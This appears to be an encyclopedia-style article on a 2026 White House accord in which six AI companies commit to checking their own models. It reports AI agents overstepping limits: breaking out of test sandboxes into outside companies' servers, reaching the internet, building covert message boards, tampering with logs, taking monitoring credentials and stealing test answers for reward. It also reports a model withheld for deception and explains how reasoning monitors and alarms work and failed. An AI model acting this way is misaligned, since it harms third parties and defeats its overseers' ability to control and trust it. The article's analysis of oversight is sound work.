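# The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the 2026 agreement on self-oversight by AI companies

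## The signing in September 2026 and what led to it

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is a one-page voluntary agreement in which six American technology companies promise to check their own artificial intelligence (AI) models. President Donald Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (now part of Elon Musk's rocket company, SpaceX) signed it at the White House on 29 September 2026. Many people date it to October, because the federal government set up a task force that month to carry it out.

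Each company commits to four layers of checks: controls on its models, an internal team that verifies those controls, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee. Stan (2026) pointed out in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* that the accord includes no penalties or timeline.

The models at issue are mostly frontier models, meaning the most capable AI models of their time. A frontier model from 2024 would look ordinary two years later. Few companies can afford to train a frontier model, because training takes data centers full of specialized chips, many of them designed by Nvidia. These data centers became a separate political problem in 2026.

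An AI agent is a model that carries out tasks by itself. Unlike a chatbot, which stops after answering a question, an agent is given a goal and some tools, such as a web browser or the ability to run programs. It issues a command, reads the result and picks the next command, sometimes for hours with nobody watching each step. A chatbot that goes wrong usually just gives a bad answer, but an agent may already have changed a file or entered somebody else's computer.

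Alignment is the degree to which a model does what its developers and users intend. It is separate from ability. Suppose a company tells an agent to score as high as it can on a test, and the agent breaks into the computer that holds the grading code. The break-in takes skill and may well raise the score, but nobody at the company wanted it. A more capable agent with the same flaw can do more damage.

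### The summer before the accord

Something close to that example happened in July 2026, when OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. They seem to have done so mainly to learn how the test's scoring worked, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* by the independent evaluator METR (August 2026). A month earlier, another OpenAI agent had breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, but the Australian government heard about it only in September, as Information Age (November 2026) reported in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) describes four cases in which the company's Claude models broke into real outside systems during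 tests that the models had been told were simulations. Meta confirmed a break-in by one of its own models, as CNN (August 2026) reported in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*. The Indian Express (September 2026) reported break-ins by Google's model in *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI*.

By the time of the signing, models from four of the six signatories had entered systems without authorization. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, called this the most alarming run of AI safety failures yet and described the accord as Washington's response.

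Employees of AI companies were pressing for something stronger. On 28 July, more than 1,100 of them published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to back an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development, the use of AI systems to build the next AI systems. They did not ask for an immediate slowdown.

In September Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, went further and called for a slowdown. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind (Google's AI laboratory) and Elon Musk backed the call, according to *AI leaders beg* (Axios, December 2026). Mark Zuckerberg did not join them, and had distanced Meta from the calls for a slowdown, according to *Tech leaders sign accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026). Zuckerberg was the accord's main author, and none of its four layers limits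 how fast a company may build AI.

Trump was also reluctant to accept outside limits. Before the meeting, as AI leaders warned that the technology might outsmart humans, he said that the United States "rejects" any global attempt to regulate it, according to ABC News' *Top AI leaders to meet with Trump at White House* (2026).

Many voters were angry about data centers. Residents across the country, from both parties, objected to the electricity the buildings use, the effect on their utility bills and other local costs. The White House had already tried to address this with the Ratepayer Protection Pledge, a promise to protect households from higher bills caused by data centers' demand for power. Fox News reported that seven companies came to sign it in March. The opposition continued, and a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *Donald Trump, tech moguls, release AI deal following White House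 luncheon*, described it as a political challenge for Republicans heading into the midterm elections of 3 November.

Three days after the signing, Gold (2026) wrote in *The AI industry balances Trump and a changing Washington* that industry leaders were bracing for a Democratic Congress despite their warm welcome at the White House. Democrats did win both houses in the midterms, as the law firm WilmerHale (November 2026) noted in *The 2026 Midterms and AI*. The companies could cite their voluntary accord with a Republican president, but it could not stop a new Congress from writing its own rules.

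### How the text came about

Before the accord, the administration was considering a national AI regulator. One proposal resembled FINRA, the private body that writes and enforces rules for American stockbrokers under the supervision of a federal agency. *Zuckerberg secretly pushed back on Trump's AI regulator plan* (The News International, 2026) reports that Trump telephoned Zuckerberg in the week of 17 August and that Zuckerberg objected to the plan. The article relays a Business Insider story based on the account of one senior White House official. According to that official, Zuckerberg argued that anyone appointed to the regulator should share the president's light-touch approach, but he did not ask Trump to drop it.

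In *Washington's two AI regulator options are both industry-run*, Constantin (2026) observed in early September that industry, not government, would run either of the two models under consideration. Even the regulator would therefore have been a form of self-regulation. The accord is lighter still, because it creates no common body with powers over the signatories, whereas FINRA can examine and fine its members.

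On 24 September, Curi (2026) first reported, in *Trump, Johnson and tech CEOs to meet on AI Sept. 29*, that Trump and House Speaker Mike Johnson would meet the heads of the technology companies. Pressure to regulate frontier developers was growing in Washington at the time.

That same week, Trump gave a state dinner for China's president, Xi Jinping, where Zuckerberg sat next to Johnson. The accord grew out of their conversation, according to *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump's AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026). Zuckerberg then talked to Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, about principles that the executives could bring to their next meeting with Trump. Zuckerberg sent around a draft before the lunch, and Huang helped win support for it among the guests.

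The sources for this story are all anonymous. Stan counts one original source and two who confirmed the account to Semafor, which published Gold's story, plus five people who spoke to Politico. The Politico sources called Zuckerberg the chief architect, and two of them also said Huang and administration officials had helped shape the text. Meta declined to comment to Politico.

The evidence that Zuckerberg wrote the accord to head off the regulator is thin. The timing and his known position are consistent with that motive, but about a month separates the telephone call from the dinner, and the account of the call comes from one official, who did not describe an attempt to stop the plan.

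### The events of 29 September

Trump began the day at the launch of America.gov, a website with an AI chatbot that helps people navigate government services. He promised never to "stifle the growth" of a technology that he expects to be bigger than the industrial revolution, and said the government would not limit AI development or support calls for "guardrails". NPR's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) covers both this speech and the afternoon's announcement. The two are compatible because the accord leaves limits to the companies rather than the government.

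Lunch followed in the East Room of the White House. Isenstadt and Curi (2026) had obtained the guest list that morning, with 31 confirmed names (*Full list of attendees at White House AI lunch*). The list included Vice President JD Vance, the Treasury and Commerce secretaries, and Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, who would later chair the task force. It also included investors, software executives and the heads of several chip companies. Huang sat on Trump's right and Musk on his left.

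Altman stayed in San Francisco for OpenAI's annual conference and sent Greg Brockman, the company's president, in his place. The day before Altman's speech there, OpenAI had halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns. Partway through the speech, according to Basu, The New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. Altman told CNBC that OpenAI was pacing its progress, "which includes sometimes not training a model."

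Seven people signed the accord: Trump, Amodei, Brockman, Huang, Musk, Zuckerberg and Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google.

Afterwards Trump led Johnson and a group of executives out to the White House driveway and took questions for about half an hour. He called the accord "morally binding" and "almost like a constitution", and praised what he called the industry's "tremendous self-policing". He argued that the companies' commercial interests would make the accord work. "If something goes wrong, their companies are at stake," he said, according to *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026). He added that the companies would police each other. Trump also suggested a committee of about ten people to watch over the effort and said he would soon name someone to oversee the agreement.

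Johnson called the document the companies had signed a "statement of principles", with voluntary commitments that set expectations. That is a more accurate legal description than "constitution", since a constitution is binding.

Trump pulled Zuckerberg forward to speak, and Zuckerberg said the accord included internal controls, ways of detecting problems, several layers of auditing, and boards of directors that would independently review what the auditors found. He also told reporters that the accord was "a start" that the whole industry could agree on, and that nobody intended it to be final.

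Amodei also called it "a start" but sounded less satisfied. He said the technology "has very real risks" and that how to address them was "still under discussion". A few weeks earlier he had asked for a slowdown, which the document he signed for Anthropic did not include. By contrast, David Sacks, an adviser to Trump on AI, said online that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety thanks to the president. Huang said, "Trust and innovation are not in conflict. Safety is how trust is earned."

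Nobody outside the room could yet compare these remarks with the text. When Scribner and colleagues asked the White House for details that afternoon, it told them to turn on notifications for Truth Social, Trump's social media site. Trump posted the page there late that evening. NPR noted that some of its contents were already company practice or had been promised earlier. Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, doubted that it was wise to place "so much faith in self-policing" after the summer's hacking disclosures, because the consequences of such incidents will grow as the models improve.

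Trump also said that the executives had agreed to ease local opposition to data centers by giving more money to schools or taking steps to cut energy costs. He predicted that data centers would become "very popular", and suggested that companies would otherwise have to build them overseas or in other locations. The data center promises are separate from the accord's four layers, which concern the AI models.

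Trump also signed an executive order that day to replace the term "artificial intelligence" in the federal government's vocabulary, as the White House announced in *President Donald J. Trump Inaugurates The Era of Super Intelligence* (2026). Agencies are to write "Super Intelligence" and "SI" in official communications, according to *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'* (Compton, 2026), and Trump called on Congress to put the new term into law. The order explains the accord's title. The federal government now uses the term for AI of any kind, including the chatbot on America.gov. The title can easily mislead because researchers have long used "superintelligence" for a hypothetical AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every field.

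### The companies that did not sign

Satya Nadella, the chief executive of Microsoft, and Jeff Bezos, the founder of Amazon, attended the lunch. Their companies are two of the largest AI companies in the country, but neither signed the accord, Stan reported.

It is unclear why they did not sign. Both companies had signed the Ratepayer Protection Pledge at the White House in March, so a general reluctance to sign things there cannot be the reason. The organizers also did not reserve the accord for companies known mainly for their AI models, since Nvidia, which is above all a chip designer, signed it. AMD and Broadcom, two other chip companies whose chief executives were on the guest list, did not sign.

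Neither Microsoft nor Amazon has made the accord's commitments for the models it trains. Both also rent out computing power and sell access to other developers' models, including some from OpenAI and Anthropic. In those cases the developer has promised the four layers of checks, but the company that runs the model for the customer has not.

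## What the accord says and what it leaves undefined

*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that Trump posted the accord as two pages, the second a page of signatures. The text is headed "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" and is written in the executives' voice, with phrases such as "we believe" and "our companies". Trump also signed, but the text contains no promises by the government.

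This fits the anonymous accounts of the drafting, in which Zuckerberg wrote the principles and Huang and administration officials helped shape them. It doesn't prove those accounts, since an official could also have written in the companies' voice. It is not publicly known who contributed which sentence.

### The clauses in order

The executives begin by stating their belief that each company is "responsible for developing its own technology safely" and for earning the trust of customers and the public as it does so. webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) quotes the sentence in full.

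The sentence makes each company responsible only for "its own" models. Anthropic answers for Claude and Google for Gemini, but nobody takes responsibility for a rival's model or for the pace that the companies set together. The slowdown Amodei had asked for would need joint action, because a company that slowed down alone would fall behind. Nothing in the sentence supports Trump's remark that the companies would police each other. "Responsible" can mean either that a company must take care or that it must pay when something goes wrong, and the signatories do not offer to pay anyone.

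The accord then sets out a general duty to have robust processes for resolving problems promptly, followed by the four layers. First, a company's internal controls should monitor the capabilities and alignment of its models during training and deployment. The signatories give cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats as examples of what to watch. The controls should also ensure that models do not hack or access technical systems "in unintended ways". Second, an internal team should check that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems. Third, an outside auditor or evaluator should assess the controls independently. Fourth, an independent committee of the board should oversee all of this work, receive the reports and make sure the company acts on them.

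Mascellino connects the hacking clause to the summer's disclosures by Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI, but the wording does not fit those incidents perfectly. Many of the break-ins happened during tests, and a test is arguably neither training nor deployment, although the words about hacking do not seem to be limited to either stage. It is also unclear whose intentions count. If a criminal asks a model to break into a bank, the break-in is what the user intended. The company would presumably still call it unintended, because it never wanted customers to use the model that way. But a strict reader could argue that the clause covers only models that misbehave on their own, not criminal use.

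The signatories expect the four layers together to reassure companies, customers and everyone else that the technology is "operating as intended". The layers cannot fully support that claim, because the internal team and the outside auditor check whether the *controls* are operating as intended. A control can work perfectly while the model does something that the control's designers never thought to look for.

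The companies also agree to meet regularly to set updated safety standards and best practices as models become more capable. They do not specify how often they will meet, or whether anyone from outside the six companies may attend. The clause is important because these meetings are the accord's only way to add the details it leaves out.

In the last passage, the signatories write, "Over time, it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations." "These steps" are the four layers, so a law that codified them would require companies to have controls, internal teams, auditors and board committees. It would not create a regulator or make companies get permission to release a model. Basu called the passage a vague reference that preserves the possibility of a tougher federal regime, but its wording is narrower than that. Congress can pass something stronger, though the signatories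 have not said that they would support it. Even for the four layers, they say only that a law "may make sense", and they don't name a bill or an event that would persuade them.

### "Should" and "committed"

The accord says that companies that train and deploy frontier models "should" implement the controls, which is weaker than the wording in some news reports. The Associated Press report by Rugaber and colleagues said the companies "would" implement them, and webindia123 wrote that the document "mandates" them. However, the signatories end by stating that "each of our companies are committed to doing this", whether or not the law requires it.

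If "should" governs the whole page, the accord is advice, and a signatory that never set up a board committee would not have broken a promise. If the closing words govern, the company would have broken one, and customers, investors and officials could fairly hold that against it.

The two verbs probably differ because they have different subjects. "Should" applies to every company that trains and deploys frontier models, including those that did not sign. The six executives who signed cannot make promises for Microsoft or Amazon, so they can only recommend. The closing words are about "our companies", for which they can make promises. On this reading, the signatories recommend the four layers to the industry and promise them on behalf of their own six companies.

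The promise is still loose, because a company can be "committed to doing" something it has not yet done. A company with no outside auditor a year after the signing could have said it was still committed to finding one. The first deadlines, which would make that answer harder to give, came only on 3 December.

### What the page leaves out

The signatories do not define "frontier model", so each company decides which of its models the promise covers. Lawmakers have usually set a numerical threshold. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025 puts it at 10^26 computing operations used in training. Any such threshold is crude, but an outsider can ask whether a model exceeds it. Under the accord, a company could decide that a smaller or cheaper version of its best model is not at the frontier, even if that version can also break into a poorly defended computer. Nvidia,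 which mainly designs chips but also trains models, has the most room to interpret the term. It could sign the accord and later conclude that none of its models qualify.

The accord also sets no threshold at which a company must stop. Under many safety proposals, if tests show that a model can do a particular dangerous thing, the developer must pause training or hold back the release until it has better safeguards. The accord asks companies to monitor capabilities and fix problems, but lets them decide what counts as a problem and whether the fix can wait until after the release. OpenAI halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns the day before the signing, which the accord would not have required it to do.

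The accord's lack of standards for the controls weakens every layer of oversight above them. Suppose a company sets an alarm that sounds only when a model has contacted a thousand outside computers. The internal team and the auditor could both truthfully report that the alarm works as intended, and the board committee would receive two clean reports about a nearly useless control. CBS News described the accord as "a set of voluntary safety standards" in *Trump and major AI executives sign "morally binding" voluntary controls*. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) wrote of "voluntary commitments to AI safety practices" in *AISN #83*, a newsletter of the Center for AI Safety. Their wording is more accurate, because a standard would specify how good a company's controls have to be.

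The companies do not promise to publish anything. Reports go to the board committee, which does not have to release them. The audits are meant to give the public confidence, but the public may never see them, and a customer choosing between two signatories cannot find out whose auditor raised objections. The accord also does not require companies to tell the people affected by a breach. Such a duty would have directly addressed the case of the Australian government, which learned in September of a breach that had happened in June.

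No government body reviews the companies' work under the accord. OpenAI, one of the signatories, had published *a blueprint for a federal framework* in June, which describes federal capabilities that "no private company can replicate". These include access to classified intelligence, secure computing environments, and expertise in defense against cyberattacks and against chemical and biological weapons. Those fields match the accord's list of areas to watch. A private auditor without access to secret information on how weapons are made may be unable to judge whether a model's answers would help someone make one. OpenAI also pointed out that frontier developers already work with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal office that tests AI models. The accord neither ends nor requires that cooperation.

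Trump told reporters that the checks were left to the companies because the models are so complex. "It's very hard to have somebody to come out and get into these models," he said, as quoted in Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. The difficulty is real, but it applies to private evaluators as well. Complexity is a poor reason to exclude the government if outsiders can make sense of the models, and if they can't, the accord's third layer is unlikely to work.

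Duball also notes that the White House announced no mechanism for enforcing the commitments. Trump said that when people use frontier models for something other than good, "we are going to nab them", and he named the Department of Justice, the FBI and the CIA. These agencies would be pursuing harm already done rather than checking whether a company had hired its auditor. Trump did not mention the Federal Trade Commission, which acts against companies that deceive consumers, although a broken public promise is closer to its usual work. Whether a court or an agency could still enforce the accord depends on laws outside the text.

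The September text also had no dates, so companies initially had no deadlines to meet. It has no procedure for leaving either, which in practice makes leaving easier. International treaties often require a government to give notice, sometimes months ahead, before it withdraws, but a signatory of the accord can simply stop doing the audits. Because it does not have to publish them, outsiders might not notice for a long time.

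These gaps make each other worse. Penalties require rules clear enough to tell when a company has broken them, and deadlines are more useful when outsiders can check whether the company met them. Publishing the auditors' reports would probably help most for the least effort. Even without agreed definitions, readers could see which models a company had left out and judge how demanding its controls were.

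### What "morally binding" can mean

Trump used the phrase when he spoke to reporters after the lunch. It implies that the accord does not legally bind the companies, and Mascellino confirms that the accord creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump did not explain the phrase further.

The plainest meaning is that the executives gave their word and ought to keep it. They could owe that promise to several parties. The text mentions customers, the public and "a safe future for everyone". Trump put more emphasis on the people who signed. In remarks published by The Jerusalem Post, he called them the biggest people in the world and added, "I signed it as president". On this view, an executive who ignores the accord lets down the president, who has many other ways to create difficulties for a company. That could be a strong incentive, but it depends on what one president cares about. On the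 day of the signing, Trump promised not to limit AI development, so he seems unlikely to punish a company for thin audits.

The phrase can also refer to reputation. Six well-known people signed a public document, and each would be embarrassed if a newspaper showed that their company had done nothing. Trump's argument that the companies themselves are "at stake" is about reputation in this sense. Reputation restrains companies only when other people can find out what they did, and the accord gives outsiders very little means of doing so.

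In a scornful commentary, Newsweek's writers argued that AI is fundamentally unable to conceive of morality, and that morality is perhaps the last word one would associate with corporate boardrooms, according to a summary in *Media Monitor* (2026). The first argument is irrelevant because the promise binds executives, who understand what a promise is, and not their models. The second is more serious, because directors have to weigh the promise against competition and investors' demands, and the promise is the only one of these they can ignore without consequences. Many critics share the view of Alex Pascal, the executive director of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, who told NPR that legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between the companies are the only way to reduce the harms of AI, as Duball reports.

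The accord may morally bind the companies to have the four layers, but it can hardly bind them to have good ones, because it doesn't define what a good one is. A signatory with no board committee has plainly broken its word. But if the committee meets once a year for twenty minutes, its chair can claim to have kept the promise, and nothing in the text proves otherwise.

### One page for six rivals

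A defender of the accord can reply that a more precise text would have had fewer signatures. Amodei wanted a slowdown, and Zuckerberg had distanced Meta from the idea. A rule about when to stop training would have reopened that argument, and so might a definition of "frontier model" that covered one company's products but not another's. Basu described the accord as "deliberately light-touch", and Trump presented it as proof that an industry divided over safety can still govern itself. The six competitors also had little time to negotiate technical rules, since Zuckerberg spoke with Johnson at the state dinner in the week before the signing.

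Details also go out of date. Johnson told reporters that technological progress had "rendered obsolete" the principles and legislative proposals in an earlier report by a House task force on AI, according to Duball. A general text could last longer than a precise one if regular meetings produce updated standards.

The drafters had models they could have borrowed from for a longer text. OpenAI published its blueprint on 2 June, a day after an executive order on AI innovation and security and in the same week as a draft of the bipartisan Great American AI Act from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) went through OpenAI's blueprint provision by provision. But the companies lacked agreement, and the short text secured less of it than its defenders suggest, since Microsoft and Amazon stayed out even though it required so little of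 signatories.

Critics answer that the signatories gave up almost nothing. Rugaber and colleagues noted that some of the steps were already company practice. Months before the lunch, OpenAI's blueprint similarly stated that frontier developers had "already adopted White House voluntary commitments". The regular meetings also have a precedent in the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI safety that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic founded with Microsoft in 2023.

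The objection is strong, but the accord still has some value. The companies started from different places, and having all four layers is different from having only some. Putting an existing practice in writing can also make it harder to drop. An employee who wants to keep an audit that a manager finds expensive can now point to the chief executive's signature. However, it is hard to measure how much the accord changed because the signatories did not record which layers each company already had in September 2026.

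## Internal controls and the teams that check them

The companies' own safety documents give some idea of what existed in the first two layers before the signing. In practice, the controls are tests, monitors, alarms, and rules about who may stop a model. The accord has about one sentence on these controls and another on the team that checks them. OpenAI's account of the July break-in at Hugging Face, which the company released a month before the signing, is far more detailed and gives a better sense of the work involved.

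### What a company measures

A company measures a model's capability by giving it difficult tasks and counting how many it completes. ExploitGym, the cybersecurity test that OpenAI was running in July, has 898 tasks, each of which requires the model to find a weakness in a piece of software and use it. Tests in biology and chemistry measure how much a model would help someone make a weapon. The company then compares the results with thresholds it set in advance. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 has two thresholds, "High" and "Critical". If a model reaches "High", OpenAI must sufficiently reduce the risk before releasing it to customers. If a model reaches "Critical", OpenAI also requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans to release the model.

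When OpenAI tests how well its strongest models can hack, it switches off certain safeguards that its customers' versions have, because a model with all its safeguards on will refuse some tasks and its score will understate its ability. OpenAI relies on a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer that should keep the model away from the internet and the company's other systems.

Alignment is harder to score because it concerns what a model tends to do rather than what it can do. One of the main tools is chain-of-thought monitoring. Many current models write out their reasoning before they act. A second model reads that reasoning and the commands that follow, and flags signs of cheating, deception or attempts to get around security. The reasoning can be surprisingly explicit. During the July incident, one agent wrote that attacking Hugging Face was "arguably unauthorized" and then returned to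 its goal. Monitoring would be much less useful if models learned to leave such thoughts out.

Unintended access to other systems also leaves traces on the network, so ordinary security software can detect an agent probing other computers much as it would a human intruder. For models that customers use, OpenAI adds filters that block dangerous requests. It also offers a reviewing model that checks an agent's riskier commands and either blocks them or asks the user for confirmation.

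### Who gets the alarm and who can stop a model

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the alert rules the company adopted after the break-in. The most severe alerts page on-call security staff and researchers at any hour. They are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false positive. This reverses the burden of proof, because staff now need a reason to let a suspicious test continue.

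An agent can still do a lot in thirty minutes. During the July incident, one agent gave another a six-minute deadline to run code on Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI is working on tools that would end a test if nobody answers the page, and it eventually wants severe problems to trigger a fully automatic shutdown.

Release decisions are slower and are made by more senior people. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, made up of safety leaders from across the company, assesses the model and recommends safeguards. The company's leadership decides whether to accept the advice, so the group can advise against a release but cannot veto it. A board committee oversees the process. The accord would not require OpenAI to give the group a veto.

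OpenAI had been less clear about who could stop a model that was still in training or testing. In August 2026, sixteen months after publishing its framework, OpenAI promised in its technical report on the incident a protocol to "clarify decision rights", including who may pause an activity and who may approve resuming it.

### How a second team checks the controls

The accord asks companies to "empower" the internal team, according to webindia123's paraphrase, but it does not list the team's powers.

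Such a team would first list every place where models run with access to tools and check which of those places have monitors switched on. It would then test the alarms by staging a harmless version of the forbidden behavior and timing the response. OpenAI's August plan includes automated probes for this purpose. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) aims to make the company's red team, the employees who attack its safeguards to find weaknesses, better at this work than all the outsiders in its established bug bounty programs, which pay people for reporting flaws.

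The team also has to review past decisions. If an alarm sounded and nobody acted, someone other than the person who decided not to act should ask why. After a repair, the team should try to reproduce the original failure before work resumes.

All of this requires records the models cannot alter. OpenAI found that agents in the July tests sometimes tried to erase or tamper with their outputs and message logs. *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) reports that agents also obtained credentials for sensors belonging to the company's security monitoring tool. A team that relied only on that tool's reports would have been trusting a system the agents might have been able to influence.

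### What the signatories already had in writing

The table compares the published commitments of OpenAI and Anthropic in the summer of 2026.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Main document | Preparedness Framework, April 2025 | Responsible Scaling Policy, version 3.4, July 2026 |
| Risks with thresholds | Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, AI self-improvement | Includes chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by misaligned models, automated research |
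| Monitoring inside the company | Since August, reasoning monitors on all training by trial and error and all tests in which models at or above the level of GPT-5.6 Sol use tools | Plans to log all critical AI development and have AI search the logs for threats and misconduct |
| Checks on the controls | Security testing and red teams, with automated probes being added | Red team, alignment assessments and attempts to defeat its own auditing methods |
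| Exception for competition | May adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards | Does not commit to its industry-wide recommendations unless others follow them |

Both companies had documented much of the first layer before the accord. The second layer is more scattered. Red teams and security tests check particular controls, but there may not be one team responsible for checking all of them.

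OpenAI's framework was also weak on the kind of failure that happened in July. It listed bypassing safety mechanisms under "Research Categories", which covered risks the company did not yet understand or could not yet test well, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* called the 2025 version clearly better than its predecessor but "totally inadequate, especially for misalignment risks". By August 2026 OpenAI was preparing another version, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

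Google, Meta and xAI had also published frameworks by 2025. Google's and Meta's tied safeguards to levels of dangerous capability, while xAI's relied more on scores in particular tests. Meta's 2025 framework focused on cyberattacks and on chemical and biological weapons, and included little about a model that acts against its developer's wishes.

Nvidia is an odd fit for both layers. They apply only to its own models, if those count as frontier models at all, because the accord does not ask Nvidia to find out what customers train on its chips. Nvidia could test its models during training like any other developer. But it releases many of them for anyone to download, and it cannot monitor or recall a model that runs on somebody else's computer. Nearly all of the checking for those models would have to happen before release.

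### The break-in at Hugging Face

ExploitGym's 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and some of those may have no solution. The agents rarely gave up. They started looking for answers outside the test, and 93 percent of the tasks they discussed with each other during the incident were among those 198.

The agents were not supposed to communicate with each other. In May, during earlier training runs, agents had found that they could leave notes for each other in an internal service that supplied software packages. By 26 May some had also used the service to reach the internet, which was forbidden. Around the same time, an internal OpenAI team noticed the notes and the internet access.

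A month later, on 26 June, agents taking the ExploitGym test gained administrator rights over the service. A security tool raised an alarm the next day. Responders traced the activity to the test and learned that agents were using the service to post messages to each other and to move through the network. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop.

The agents' heavy traffic knocked the service out on 4 July. The next day, responders took it offline, revoked the agents' credentials and blocked the weaknesses they had found. OpenAI resumed its cyber tests on 7 July. On 8 July agents were back on the internet by a different route and had built a new message board. Greenblatt (2026) reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes used an unsanctioned message board between 7 and 13 July.

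On 10 July one agent found 14 Hugging Face user credentials exposed online and shared them on the board. Over the next three days agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, took full control of at least one and downloaded four private code repositories. Agents then read 956 stored secrets on OpenAI's own research network, Sabin reported. OpenAI said none of this affected its customers' data or its products.

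Most of the agents already had the answers they needed. They continued because they had read the public description of the test and believed the grader would also check how they had found the answers. OpenAI's version of the grader did not check this, so continuing earned them no extra points.

Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, before OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). An alarm at OpenAI on 19 July started an investigation, which connected the alarm to the intrusion a day later. OpenAI announced its involvement on 21 July.

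### Where the two layers should have acted

The first layer could have acted during training. OpenAI later found that attempts to probe the test environment had become more common during a training run that contributed to the main model behind the break-in. In one case an agent broke into where the answer was stored, copied it and received a reward, which made similar behavior more likely. Then, in late May, employees saw agents do two things that the agents should not have been able to do. The leaders who handled the outage in July still did not know that the message board existed or understand what the agents' communication meant.

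The clearest failure came on 27 June. The alarm worked, and the responders correctly identified its source, but the test continued. Better detection would not have helped, because detection had already worked. A rule like the one OpenAI adopted in August would probably have stopped the test, because nobody could have shown that the alert was a false positive.

The second team should have acted before any of this. OpenAI ran reasoning monitors on many of its large training runs and on most of its employees' use of coding agents, but not on these cyber tests. An inventory of the monitors would have revealed the gap, even if no one had predicted how the agents would break out. The monitors would not have spoiled the tests either, because a monitor can read a model's reasoning without blocking its actions.

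OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The estimate is plausible but may be too optimistic, because OpenAI has improved its monitors using what it learned from the incident. A page would have helped only if the person who received it had stopped the test.

The second team had another chance to act between 5 and 7 July. Its job under the accord is to make sure that problems are fixed. The responders had fixed the specific weaknesses that the agents had used, but not the agents' habit of looking for new ones. If the restart had needed the team's approval, the team could have asked whether the same agents would try again, as they did within a day.

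OpenAI concedes in its summary that some early signals "should have triggered an earlier response", but its technical report says only that they "could have". *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem* points out the difference. "Should" is the better word for 27 June, when staff had both the alarm and the explanation.

The main model was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release. A company that interpreted the accord as a set of checks before release would not have checked it at all. The accord's phrase "during training and deployment" is therefore valuable, even though it does not mention testing.

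### The warnings from employees

Months before the break-in, two OpenAI employees emailed top executives their concerns about how the company was monitoring its newest models during tests. Executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so the models could come out on time, according to The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026). The employees said the company added no security measures in response. The psychologist and AI critic Gary Marcus reproduced the article's opening in *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (2026) and called for OpenAI's management to be replaced.

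Reporters have seen the emails but the public has not, so it is unclear whether the employees were referring to the tests that later went wrong. Their complaint does match OpenAI's admission that its reasoning monitors were not running on those tests. It also fits an older pattern, since some staff had raised concerns about security practices even before ChatGPT came out in late 2022, according to Reuters' *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years* (2026).

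*消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视* (杨, 2026), a Chinese summary of the Times article, reports that employees said many everyday security decisions fell to Greg Brockman, the president, and Dane Stuckey, the chief information security officer. Brockman later signed the accord for OpenAI. An OpenAI spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that the company takes every report seriously and has dedicated channels for raising concerns, but needs to improve faster.

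The second layer needs more than a channel for raising concerns. The two employees apparently got their concerns to the top of the company, but they had no power to delay the tests. A team with the right to postpone a test until the monitors were running would not have needed to persuade anyone.

### The release that OpenAI stopped

OpenAI's decision to halt the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra the day before the signing is the best evidence that internal checks can work. The company had planned to release the model in October. Reuters (September 2026) reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within its authorized tasks.

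This decision was costly, and no law or regulator had ordered it. It also concerned alignment, where OpenAI's written framework was weakest. The tests found a problem before customers had the model, and the leadership acted on the result.

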